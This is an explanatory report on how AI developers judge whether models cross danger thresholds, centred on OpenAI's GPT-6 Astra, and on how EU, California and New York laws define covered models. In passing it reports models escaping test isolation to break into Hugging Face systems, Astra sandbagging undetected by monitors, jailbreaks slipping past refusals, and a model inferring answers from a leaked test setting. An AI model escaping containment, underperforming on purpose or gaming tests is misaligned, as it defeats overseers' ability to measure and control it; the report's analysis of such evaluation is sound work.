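
A company with a safety framework has to decide whether each new model has reached one of the framework's thresholds. Nobody can check directly whether a model would help a novice build a biological weapon, so the company judges from indirect evidence.

### From the wording to a verdict

A company first chooses tests to stand in for the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, gives an example from biology. OpenAI's High threshold concerns help for novices, and OpenAI assumes that one of their main obstacles is laboratory work, especially the know-how that people learn at the bench and seldom write down. It therefore gave Astra four sets of questions about experiments that had gone wrong. A high score shows that the model has knowledge that OpenAI thinks novices lack, but not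 that a novice could make a weapon with its help.

Each test has a pass mark based on how human experts did. For one test, 19 scientists with PhDs answered the same questions, and their 80th-percentile score, 54%, became the pass mark. Another test's mark is based on only 12 experts, so a few high scorers largely determined it.

The next step is elicitation, the effort to bring out the best a model can do. METR lists full elicitation among the common elements of companies' frameworks. It matters because users will have months after release to find better prompts and tools than the testers did. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could break into well-protected software, it used the highest reasoning setting and let the model divide the work among up to 64 subagents, copies of the model working in parallel.

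Refusals complicate elicitation because a model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may still be able to answer it. OpenAI therefore counted every refusal as a success in the High tests for biology. For the Critical threshold, it also tested a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which doesn't refuse such requests.

The company then compares the scores with the marks:

| Laboratory troubleshooting test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
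|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, some questions with images | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Published procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Unpublished procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI reports that Astra passed three of the four tests. Without the adjustment for refusals, it would have passed two. The result of the third test depended on how 16 of its 60 questions were scored. Astra declined or only partly answered those 16, and answered 38 others correctly.

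Finally, people have to judge what the scores mean. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on a model's safeguards, and the company's leadership decides. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology, and it accepts that studies of people working in real laboratories might change that conclusion.

### What "cannot rule out" does

Test results often can't settle whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 60% success rate, and a model succeeds at 22 of 40 tasks, or 55%. With so few tasks, its true rate could plausibly be from 40% to 70%. A company would then add safeguards if its policy requires them whenever it can't rule out a crossing, but not if the policy requires them only after the company has shown that the model crossed the threshold.

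The second policy puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead without the safeguards. Because inconclusive results count against release, a developer that believes its model is safe will want more evidence. It would have little reason to pay for better tests if inconclusive results counted as permission. With 1,000 tasks and the same 55% success rate, the plausible range would shrink to between 52% and 58%, and the company could rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

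The phrase "rule out" doesn't specify how low the probability must be. A company may accept a 10% chance, while a critic might insist on 1%. The policy also produces false alarms, and once a model passes every available test, the company may never again be able to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

One response is to apply some of a threshold's consequences without first settling whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed its old threshold for AI research, but it maintained that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. This avoided a dispute over an increasingly subjective finding, at least for this one requirement.

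### Astra and the Critical cybersecurity threshold

The most consequential "cannot rule out" decision so far came on August 7, 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model still in development. It based this conclusion on several days of internal tests and expert opinions. OpenAI had rated all its earlier models High at most.

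OpenAI began to tighten its controls on Astra although nobody had yet shown that the model could meet either part of the Critical threshold, either by exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems or by running new kinds of attack given only a goal. It isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and used automated monitors to check Astra's reasoning for signs of dangerous actions. It also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the first report of the decision, describes the slowdown as a requirement of OpenAI's framework.

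Other pauses that summer had a different cause. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models escaped their isolation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI later tied this pause to the Hugging Face incident. It was also holding back its largest planned training run. The company estimated that the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

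Some training and testing of Astra already met the new security standard, so OpenAI continued it while many other tasks waited. A stricter reading of the Critical level would have required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Instead, the company decided which safeguards were adequate while some work continued.

In its August 18 statement, OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* called this a rewrite, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted its rules were outdated. OpenAI itself said, more mildly, that it wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework, with more attention to risks during training.

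On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. OpenAI had previously said that it "cannot rule out" this possibility. The large training run had restarted four days before the announcement.

The best evidence came from tests on real software, which the system card describes further. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version they had tested lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained control of the operating system within 12 hours. Both attacks used previously unknown flaws.

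An outside company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra's abilities were uneven even within cybersecurity. In another set of Irregular's tests, it averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws but only 52% on evading detection.

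A lawyer could have used Irregular's results to argue that Astra fell short of the Critical threshold, which refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's own experts had described successes against only two. OpenAI took the more cautious reading. This was sensible because a model that can break a major browser by itself in two days is probably a danger to other systems too. But the finding depended on a judgement about how far those successes would generalise, and no single score could have settled that.

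OpenAI released the model on September 3, the day Brockman suggested that AGI had arrived and 27 days after the first warning. Reaching Critical doesn't forbid release, but the company also had to judge that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. In a test of prompts designed to trick it into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one attempt in 12 still got past the model, so OpenAI also relied on separate software to block dangerous answers and look for suspicious users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company at first restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

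Astra's apparent abilities depend heavily on the user's level of access. Under the ordinary safeguards, it completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing code to demonstrate a security flaw. With the permissions that OpenAI gives to approved defenders, it completed 92%. A threshold that applied to the product as most customers receive it would therefore have missed nearly all of this ability. OpenAI's threshold rightly applies to what the model can do, because someone may steal the model or find a way around the safeguards.

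### A government test, with conditions

The UK's AI Security Institute provided the strongest outside evidence three months later. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes an attack on the institute's most difficult simulated company network. The institute had planned the network around likely threats and reviewed its security design. It had not planted a weakness for the attacker to find, although exercises of this kind often include one.

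GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If the attempts were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely under these conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing power.

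Three conditions affect what the result means. The institute had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

The threshold concerns ability, so switching off the safeguards does not weaken the evidence about it, though the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. The absence of defenders matters more, because a real company might have noticed the intruder and shut it out, and evasion was one of Astra's weaker skills in Irregular's tests. The extra access is the most problematic condition, since the model may have skipped a step it would otherwise have found difficult. Repeating the test without the error would show how much the extra access mattered.

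The institute believes the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The result best fits the second part of the threshold, which covers carrying out new attacks when given only a goal. It is weaker evidence for the first part, which refers to "many" real systems, because the test used one simulated network.

### The framework that has not appeared

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have published a successor to its April 2025 framework, and there is no sign that it has moved the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It used the existing wording when it rated Astra in September, which at least avoided the doubts that Anthropic's last-minute rewrite of its AI research threshold had raised.

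In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still "working on a framework" to make this formal practice.

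The second, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, came out on November 18 and describes the company's practices from training to public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

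Both proposals extend the logic of "cannot rule out". A capability threshold requires action when a model becomes dangerous enough, but a safety case requires the developer to justify each step even if no test has found a danger. This helps with uneven models, whose most dangerous skill may be one that nobody tested. But the developer still decides whether its own argument is good enough, and a long document can make a weak argument harder to spot.

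### Biology: strong answers, uncertain hands

An attack on software either works or fails, and testers can try it safely on an isolated computer. In biology, testers have to rely more on substitute tests, and models' results on these vary widely.

OpenAI's tests for the Critical threshold in biology assess whether a model could help an expert design something new. The company gave Astra four prediction tasks, such as estimating how changes to a protein would affect how it works. Three of them used unpublished experimental results, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. Astra scored below the mark on all four. It scored 0.40 on the protein task, against a mark of 0.60, and its best version scored 0.45 on a task about how well viruses enter cells, against a mark of 0.75.

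OpenAI concluded that Astra didn't need Critical safeguards in biology. It reasoned that design is a bottleneck, so a model that can't do design can't cross the threshold. This holds if every route to the threshold requires the model to do the design. But the threshold covers help to experts, and an expert might supply the design while the model helps with something else. The test marks are also uncertain. OpenAI says they were difficult to set, and for the three newest tests it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

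SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found similarly uneven results. Astra scored 57.8% on a virology test, the highest SecureBio had seen, but it scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on another biology test, 61.6% against 67.6%. When asked to rebuild AI models for biology from published papers, a version of Astra reached 83% of the original models' performance, compared with 69% for its predecessor. An average of such results would do little to show which step of a dangerous project the model could help with.

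Anthropic has reached similar split verdicts. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, from September 2026, it treated that model as having reached its lower threshold, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel ones. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the November verdict but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. If he is right, a finding that one model has not crossed the threshold gives little warning about the next model.

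A trial with people is the most direct way to measure uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) randomly divided 153 novices into two groups, one that could use AI models and one that had only the internet. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together represented the main stages of a virology project. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

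The finding is somewhat reassuring, but the trial had little power to detect an effect because only about nine participants completed the core tasks. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 7% to 14%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. The AI group also did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was significant either.

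The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones were available by the time the paper appeared, so it can't show whether Astra or Opus 5.5 helps novices. It is still useful as a warning about written tests, on which models were already doing well in 2025. Evidently, a model can work out how to fix an experiment without being able to get a beginner to carry out the fix. A company that relied on the trial alone would probably set its safeguards too low, while one that relied on written tests alone may be setting them too high. Given the possible harm, OpenAI and Anthropic are right to lean towards setting them too high until someone repeats the trial with current models.

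### AI research: 90%, 26% or neither

Many figures describe AI's contribution to AI research, but they measure different things. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. In a September post, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

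Anthropic's threshold is met if AI has doubled the pace of progress or could replace the entire research staff. Neither figure shows whether that has happened. If writing code takes 30% of a researcher's time and Claude reduces this to nothing, the other 70% of the work remains, so the researcher gets through about 1.4 times as much (1 ÷ 0.7), even though Claude writes all of the code. The 45-fold increase is even less informative. If progress rose in proportion to the amount of code, Anthropic's models would be improving 45 times as fast as in 2024, which nobody claims.

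The 26% estimate is more relevant because it covers research as a whole, not only the typing. If people led the other 74% and each part was equally valuable, Claude raised the total amount of research to about 1.35 times what people led (1 ÷ 0.74). Under the earlier simple model, in which research labour and computing power matter equally, this would speed up algorithmic progress by only about 16%. But the estimate leaves out Claude's help on projects that people lead, which could be the larger effect. It also depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude in effect helped to assess its own contribution.

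A share of 26% is clearly too low to meet the threshold for replacing staff. Its growth from under 1% in six months is more worrying, particularly because Anthropic's policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. The share can't keep growing at that rate for long, and the last tasks that models take over may be those they find hardest, such as deciding which questions are worth asking.

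OpenAI relies more on tests of individual research skills. It gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 (78%), which was below the company's threshold for High. Astra was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model, though OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show it can run training at full scale. OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached High in AI self-improvement.

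These tests have the opposite weakness to Anthropic's figures, because they show what a model can do on a well-defined task but not how much faster the company is moving as a result. A model could fail a fifth of the debugging tasks and still double the pace of research if people quickly finished the ones it failed. It could also pass them all and barely change the pace if experiments were waiting for computing power. To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold based on pace, a company would do better to measure the pace directly, as METR has tried to do with Anthropic's data. It could then use the other figures to work out how much of the change is due to AI.

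### How the judgement goes wrong

Tests become less useful as models improve. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, even at its lowest reasoning setting. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test, and this one was partly due to memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that one. OpenAI responded by building a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

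Two of OpenAI's four High tests for biology may also be near the end of their usefulness, and the company is considering dropping them. Astra passed both. If OpenAI dropped them without a replacement, Astra would be left with one pass and one failure, and the argument for rating it High would look weaker even though the model had not changed.

A badly made test can also mislead by leaking information about its answers. OpenAI retired a biology test that presented five candidate proteins without revealing how many were correct. Some intermediate versions of the model inferred that only one was correct because a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name.

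Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had not used basic techniques such as letting a model reason step by step, or making several attempts and keeping the best. Extra attempts alone can take a model past a threshold, as in the earlier example of paid work, and so can more time. A tester who had stopped Astra's attack on the browser after 24 hours would have recorded a failure.

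Thorough elicitation can also take longer than a fixed schedule allows. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late to improve its elicitation, then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. The longer interval allows better tests, but a model can change a lot in six months.

A model may also behave differently when it notices that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to do so, could deliberately underperform in tests without the company's monitors catching it. This doesn't show that Astra underperformed in the tests behind its ratings, and OpenAI found that it respected safety restrictions more than its predecessor did. But the ability makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill. Success is much harder to fake. A working attack on a browser proves that the model can carry one out, whereas a failed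 biology task might mean that the model couldn't do it, didn't try or had a poor setup. Findings that a model is below a threshold therefore deserve more suspicion than findings that it has crossed one.

The last difficulty is that developers judge their own models. OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests, set most of the marks and decided what the results meant. The people doing this work can also lose standing inside the company. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, shortly before the Astra decision, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

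The Astra case shows that companies grading their own models don't always choose the convenient answer. OpenAI gave its model the worst possible rating and delayed parts of its development. But the rating also advertised how powerful the model was, and OpenAI cleared it for release within the same month. A company's honesty is tested more when it then judges whether its safeguards are good enough, because it can't release the model if it decides they aren't.

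Outsiders have begun to check more of this. Irregular and SecureBio tested Astra before release, and in November OpenAI announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which are the subjects of that second judgement, but OpenAI's leadership still decides whether to release a model.

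## Writing a law around training compute and generality

California has turned part of this voluntary system into law. Its largest AI developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York will require the same from January 1, 2027. A law that imposes such duties has to specify which models they cover. As the Astra case showed, a developer can only judge whether a model is dangerous by testing it after it exists. The laws in force therefore use training compute and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks a model can do, as stand-ins for capability.

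### Why lawmakers count operations

Compute is the most common legal test for the most advanced models, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the test is appealing because models tend to become more capable as developers train them with more compute, and because compute is a single number that outsiders can verify. Developers can also estimate it before training, so they know early whether the law will apply.

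For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) × the number of training tokens (pieces of text). It can also be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed in use. At half their peak speed, 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about three months to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York. The EU's strictest duties start at 10^25, a tenth as much.

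The weakness of a law based on training compute is that it uses compute as a proxy for ability, and ability as a proxy for risk. A model can be far more or less dangerous than its compute suggests.

Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was the first to use a line of 10^26 operations, which no model on the market had crossed at the time. The order's main definition described dangerous abilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to create biological weapons. The compute line was a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set a line 1,000 times lower, at 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law kept the 10^26 line, though not the lower one for biology.

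California's first attempt at a law, SB 1047, shows how hard it is to add a second test to a compute threshold. The May 2024 version also covered models that their developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would have included efficient models that used less compute. After industry objections, legislators replaced this performance test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, so the second test now narrowed the law. If the price of computing halved, a developer could use twice as much before reaching $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) treats the change as an example of politics weakening regulation. Governor Newsom vetoed the amended bill.

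### Generality in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has one set of duties for all general-purpose AI models and a second set for those with "systemic risk". It defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It doesn't specify how many tasks a model must perform or how well.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), the European Commission concluded that a precise list of abilities wasn't feasible and offered an "indicative criterion" instead. A model probably counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The draft set the threshold at 10^22 (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission raised it because the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups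 and research nonprofits, which it didn't consider typical of what the law should cover.

The threshold is meant to approximate the compute used to train a model with about a billion parameters on a lot of data, but the match is loose. One of the guidelines' examples has 3.8 billion parameters but used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on about eleven times as much text, so it used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and is above the threshold.

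The criterion can also give way to the facts. The Commission works through several models that used 10^24 FLOP, ten times the mark:

| What the model does | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Language, after training on a broad range of text | Yes | Likely |
| Transcribes speech | Yes, it generates text | No, too narrow |
| Writes and sings songs from a prompt | Yes, it generates speech | No, too narrow |
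| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Models the weather or physical systems | No | No |

A law that covers only general models exempts a narrow model however capable it is. This is harmless for a chess program that beats every grandmaster, but the law also exempts a model that is superhuman at designing toxins and can do nothing else. Requiring breadth is useful in a contract about AGI, because it stops AlphaFold from qualifying, but in a safety law it leaves out dangerous narrow models.

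A broad model can pass the test even if its abilities are uneven. The test requires success at "a wide range" of tasks, but it doesn't specify how many domains that means or require success in any particular one, so GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage would not have affected its status.

### Systemic risk above 10^25

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be before training starts.

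The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, for example because an expensive training run went badly. It must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't support the argument, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk and not as a reason to deny that the risk exists.

This argument would be harder to assess for a model with uneven abilities. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics while Claude models led in software engineering. If a third company's model were the best in the world at hacking and mediocre at everything else, it would be unclear whether it would "match or exceed" the most advanced models, because the guidelines mention benchmark scores but not how to combine them. Since the purpose is to catch serious risks, the Commission should treat a lead in one dangerous domain as enough, but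 a provider could reasonably argue that the text refers to models' capabilities as a whole.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons.

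The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI but kept this test. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the text as of July 27, 2026, still sets the presumption at 10^25 and marks no change. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

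### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 covers a "frontier model", which it defines as a "foundation model" trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one that its developer trained on a broad data set and designed for "generality of output", and that is adaptable to many different tasks. This wording, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), concerns what the model is designed for, whereas EU law concerns what it can do. A model trained with enough compute would therefore still count in California if it failed at half its intended tasks.

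Most of the duties apply only when a model crosses the compute threshold and its developer has enough revenue to count as a "large frontier developer" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Such a developer, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Carnegie also noted that outside analysts thought only a few models had passed the compute threshold by October 2025.

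New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original tests with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. Illinois has since passed a similar law, which Maldonado says uses the same definition. The final New York text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, differs from California's mainly in how the state supervises developers:

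| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | Describe how they approach ten topics, including capability thresholds | Describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred |
| Summarise risks from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
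| File a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs (large developers) | No | Yes |

Both states let each company write its own capability thresholds, but a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. In New York, a breach can cost $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. An earlier version of the law allowed up to $10 million and $30 million, according to CCIA, a technology trade association. New York's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law in November 2026, and another state office opened registration, as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

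The revenue test leaves a gap for well-funded newcomers. Suppose a start-up has $5 billion from investors and $100 million in revenue, and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It must publish basic facts about the model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a safety framework. New York's penalties for breaking those rules apply only to large developers, so the state has little means of enforcing the start-up's duties. CCIA objected that small companies can build models as risky as those of large ones. California's law itself acknowledges that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

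### What counts as a catastrophe

Both states define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. This is a much lower threshold than OpenAI's "severe harm", so a framework that deals only with severe harm would leave out risks that the law covers.

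The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it could evade the control of its developer or user. It could also carry out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", either a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it.

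The last condition has the same gap as the "end-to-end" thresholds in company frameworks. If a criminal carries out the one step of an attack that the model can't, a literal reading would count that as meaningful human intervention, and the attack would fall outside the definition even if it did $2 billion in damage. A court might decide that the legislature didn't mean "oversight" to include a criminal's involvement, but it would be harder to decide the same about "intervention". The condition on weapons has no exception for human intervention.

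### Three models under three laws

Consider three invented models, each available in the EU, California and New York.

Helix is a specialist biology model that a small start-up trained on protein and DNA sequences, using 5 × 10^22 operations. It produces only sequences, and it is better than any scientist at predicting which mutations help a virus spread.

Atlas is a large general model from a company with $2 billion in revenue. It was trained using 3 × 10^26 operations. It is excellent at programming and mathematics but poor at biology.

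Pocket is a small general model that another company, with $50 million in revenue, distilled from Atlas. Distillation means training a small model to imitate a large one, often using the large model's answers. Pocket has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of them generated by Atlas. It gained much of Atlas's programming skill.

Training Pocket took 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^13 operations, or about 4.8 × 10^23. For the systemic-risk test, the EU also counts the compute used to generate private training data. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so if Atlas has 500 billion parameters, generating its trillion tokens took 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 operations, or 10^24. Pocket's total is about 1.5 × 10^24.

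| | Helix | Atlas | Pocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No duties as a general-purpose model | Documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content, plus risk testing and mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content |
| SB 53 | None | Framework, public report on the model, internal-use summaries, incident reports | None |
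| RAISE Act | None | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of costs | None |

The EU duties come from Articles 53 and 55 of the act, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces as amended in 2026. Pocket's developer could also skip the documentation if it released Pocket under a free and open-source licence and published the model's weights and other details.

None of these rules cover Helix, although it may be the most dangerous of the three. The Commission can't designate it, because designation applies only to general-purpose models. Under the two state laws, it meets neither the compute test nor the generality test. If someone used Helix to engineer a deadly outbreak, that would not count as a "catastrophic risk", because the term requires a frontier model. Helix would also have fallen below the 2023 order's compute threshold for biology models, but a version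 with four times the compute would have crossed it.

Atlas's developer has the most duties, and the model's weakness in biology removes none of them. The developer must still set a threshold for biological weapons and test whether Atlas reaches it. If Atlas falls well short, the framework will probably require no biological safeguards. The compute line determines only which developers must test for dangerous abilities, and the results determine what those developers must do about them. This approach suits uneven general models well, because once the law has made a company test, the company can apply an any-domain rule.

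Pocket's developer has almost no duties, despite the model's inherited skill. Only the EU could impose more, by designating Pocket if its abilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

### Distillation and borrowed weights

Distillation lets a developer get much of a large model's ability with less training compute. The EU guidelines expressly exclude the compute used to train the parent model, so Atlas's 3 × 10^26 operations don't count towards Pocket's total.

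The EU's rules count synthetic data that the developer discards. Suppose Pocket's developer had asked Atlas for ten answers to each question and kept the best one. Atlas would have used 10^25 operations to write 10 trillion tokens, and Pocket would have crossed the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But compute used to generate synthetic data doesn't count if the data is publicly accessible, so the developer could bring the total back down to 4.8 × 10^23 by publishing everything Atlas had written. This would give rivals useful training data, so few companies would do it just to avoid the rules, but a developer of open models might publish the data anyway.

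The result could be different if Atlas's own developer made Pocket. If the developer started from a trimmed copy of Atlas's weights, it would have to count the compute used to train them, which would put Pocket far over the threshold. If it started with fresh weights and trained them on Atlas's answers, Atlas's compute would not count. But the guidelines also treat whatever a provider develops downstream of a large training run as the same model, and their rationale for defining "model" broadly mentions distillation. The Commission could use this passage to argue that Pocket is a version of Atlas, with all of Atlas's duties.

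New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models until the March amendment removed them, Maldonado notes. The earlier text covered these smaller models only if they cost at least $5 million to build, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. A rule like that would exempt students and hobbyists but cover many commercial models, although a state would have to prove where a model's training data came from. Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses spending instead of compute, Reason Foundation explains. It covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, so a large company couldn't avoid the law by making its models smaller.

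### Training that continues after release

A model can gain abilities after it is released. California and New York count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26-operation threshold, so a developer can't stay below it by training in stages. The developer must also publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version. But its own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial, which gives it a good deal of control over its reporting.

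Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and releases the weights, and another company trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The finished model has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold. But the law defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, and on a natural reading neither company has. The text doesn't settle whether the second company's total includes the original training run. A regulator could argue that it does, because the law counts that run when it measures the model.

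Under EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified model is too. A smaller modification can take the total past 10^25 operations without making the second company a provider. For example, if the original training used 9 × 10^24 operations and the modification used 2 × 10^24, the second company has added only 22%. But if it was working on behalf of the first company, the first company remains responsible for the whole model.

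A fraction of compute is also a poor measure of danger. Someone can remove a model's safeguards, or teach it about pathogens, with a tiny share of the original training compute. The guidelines partly address this by making the one-third threshold only indicative. The underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", so the Commission could decide that a small but dangerous modification meets it. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. SB 1047 would have used fixed thresholds, 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million, which also miss small modifications.

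### Compute spent on answers

All three laws measure training compute, but a model can also become more capable by using more compute on each answer. Maldonado points out that reasoning models use much of their compute on individual queries, which makes training compute a poor guide to their capabilities. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness varied more than threefold with the reasoning setting, while its training compute stayed the same.

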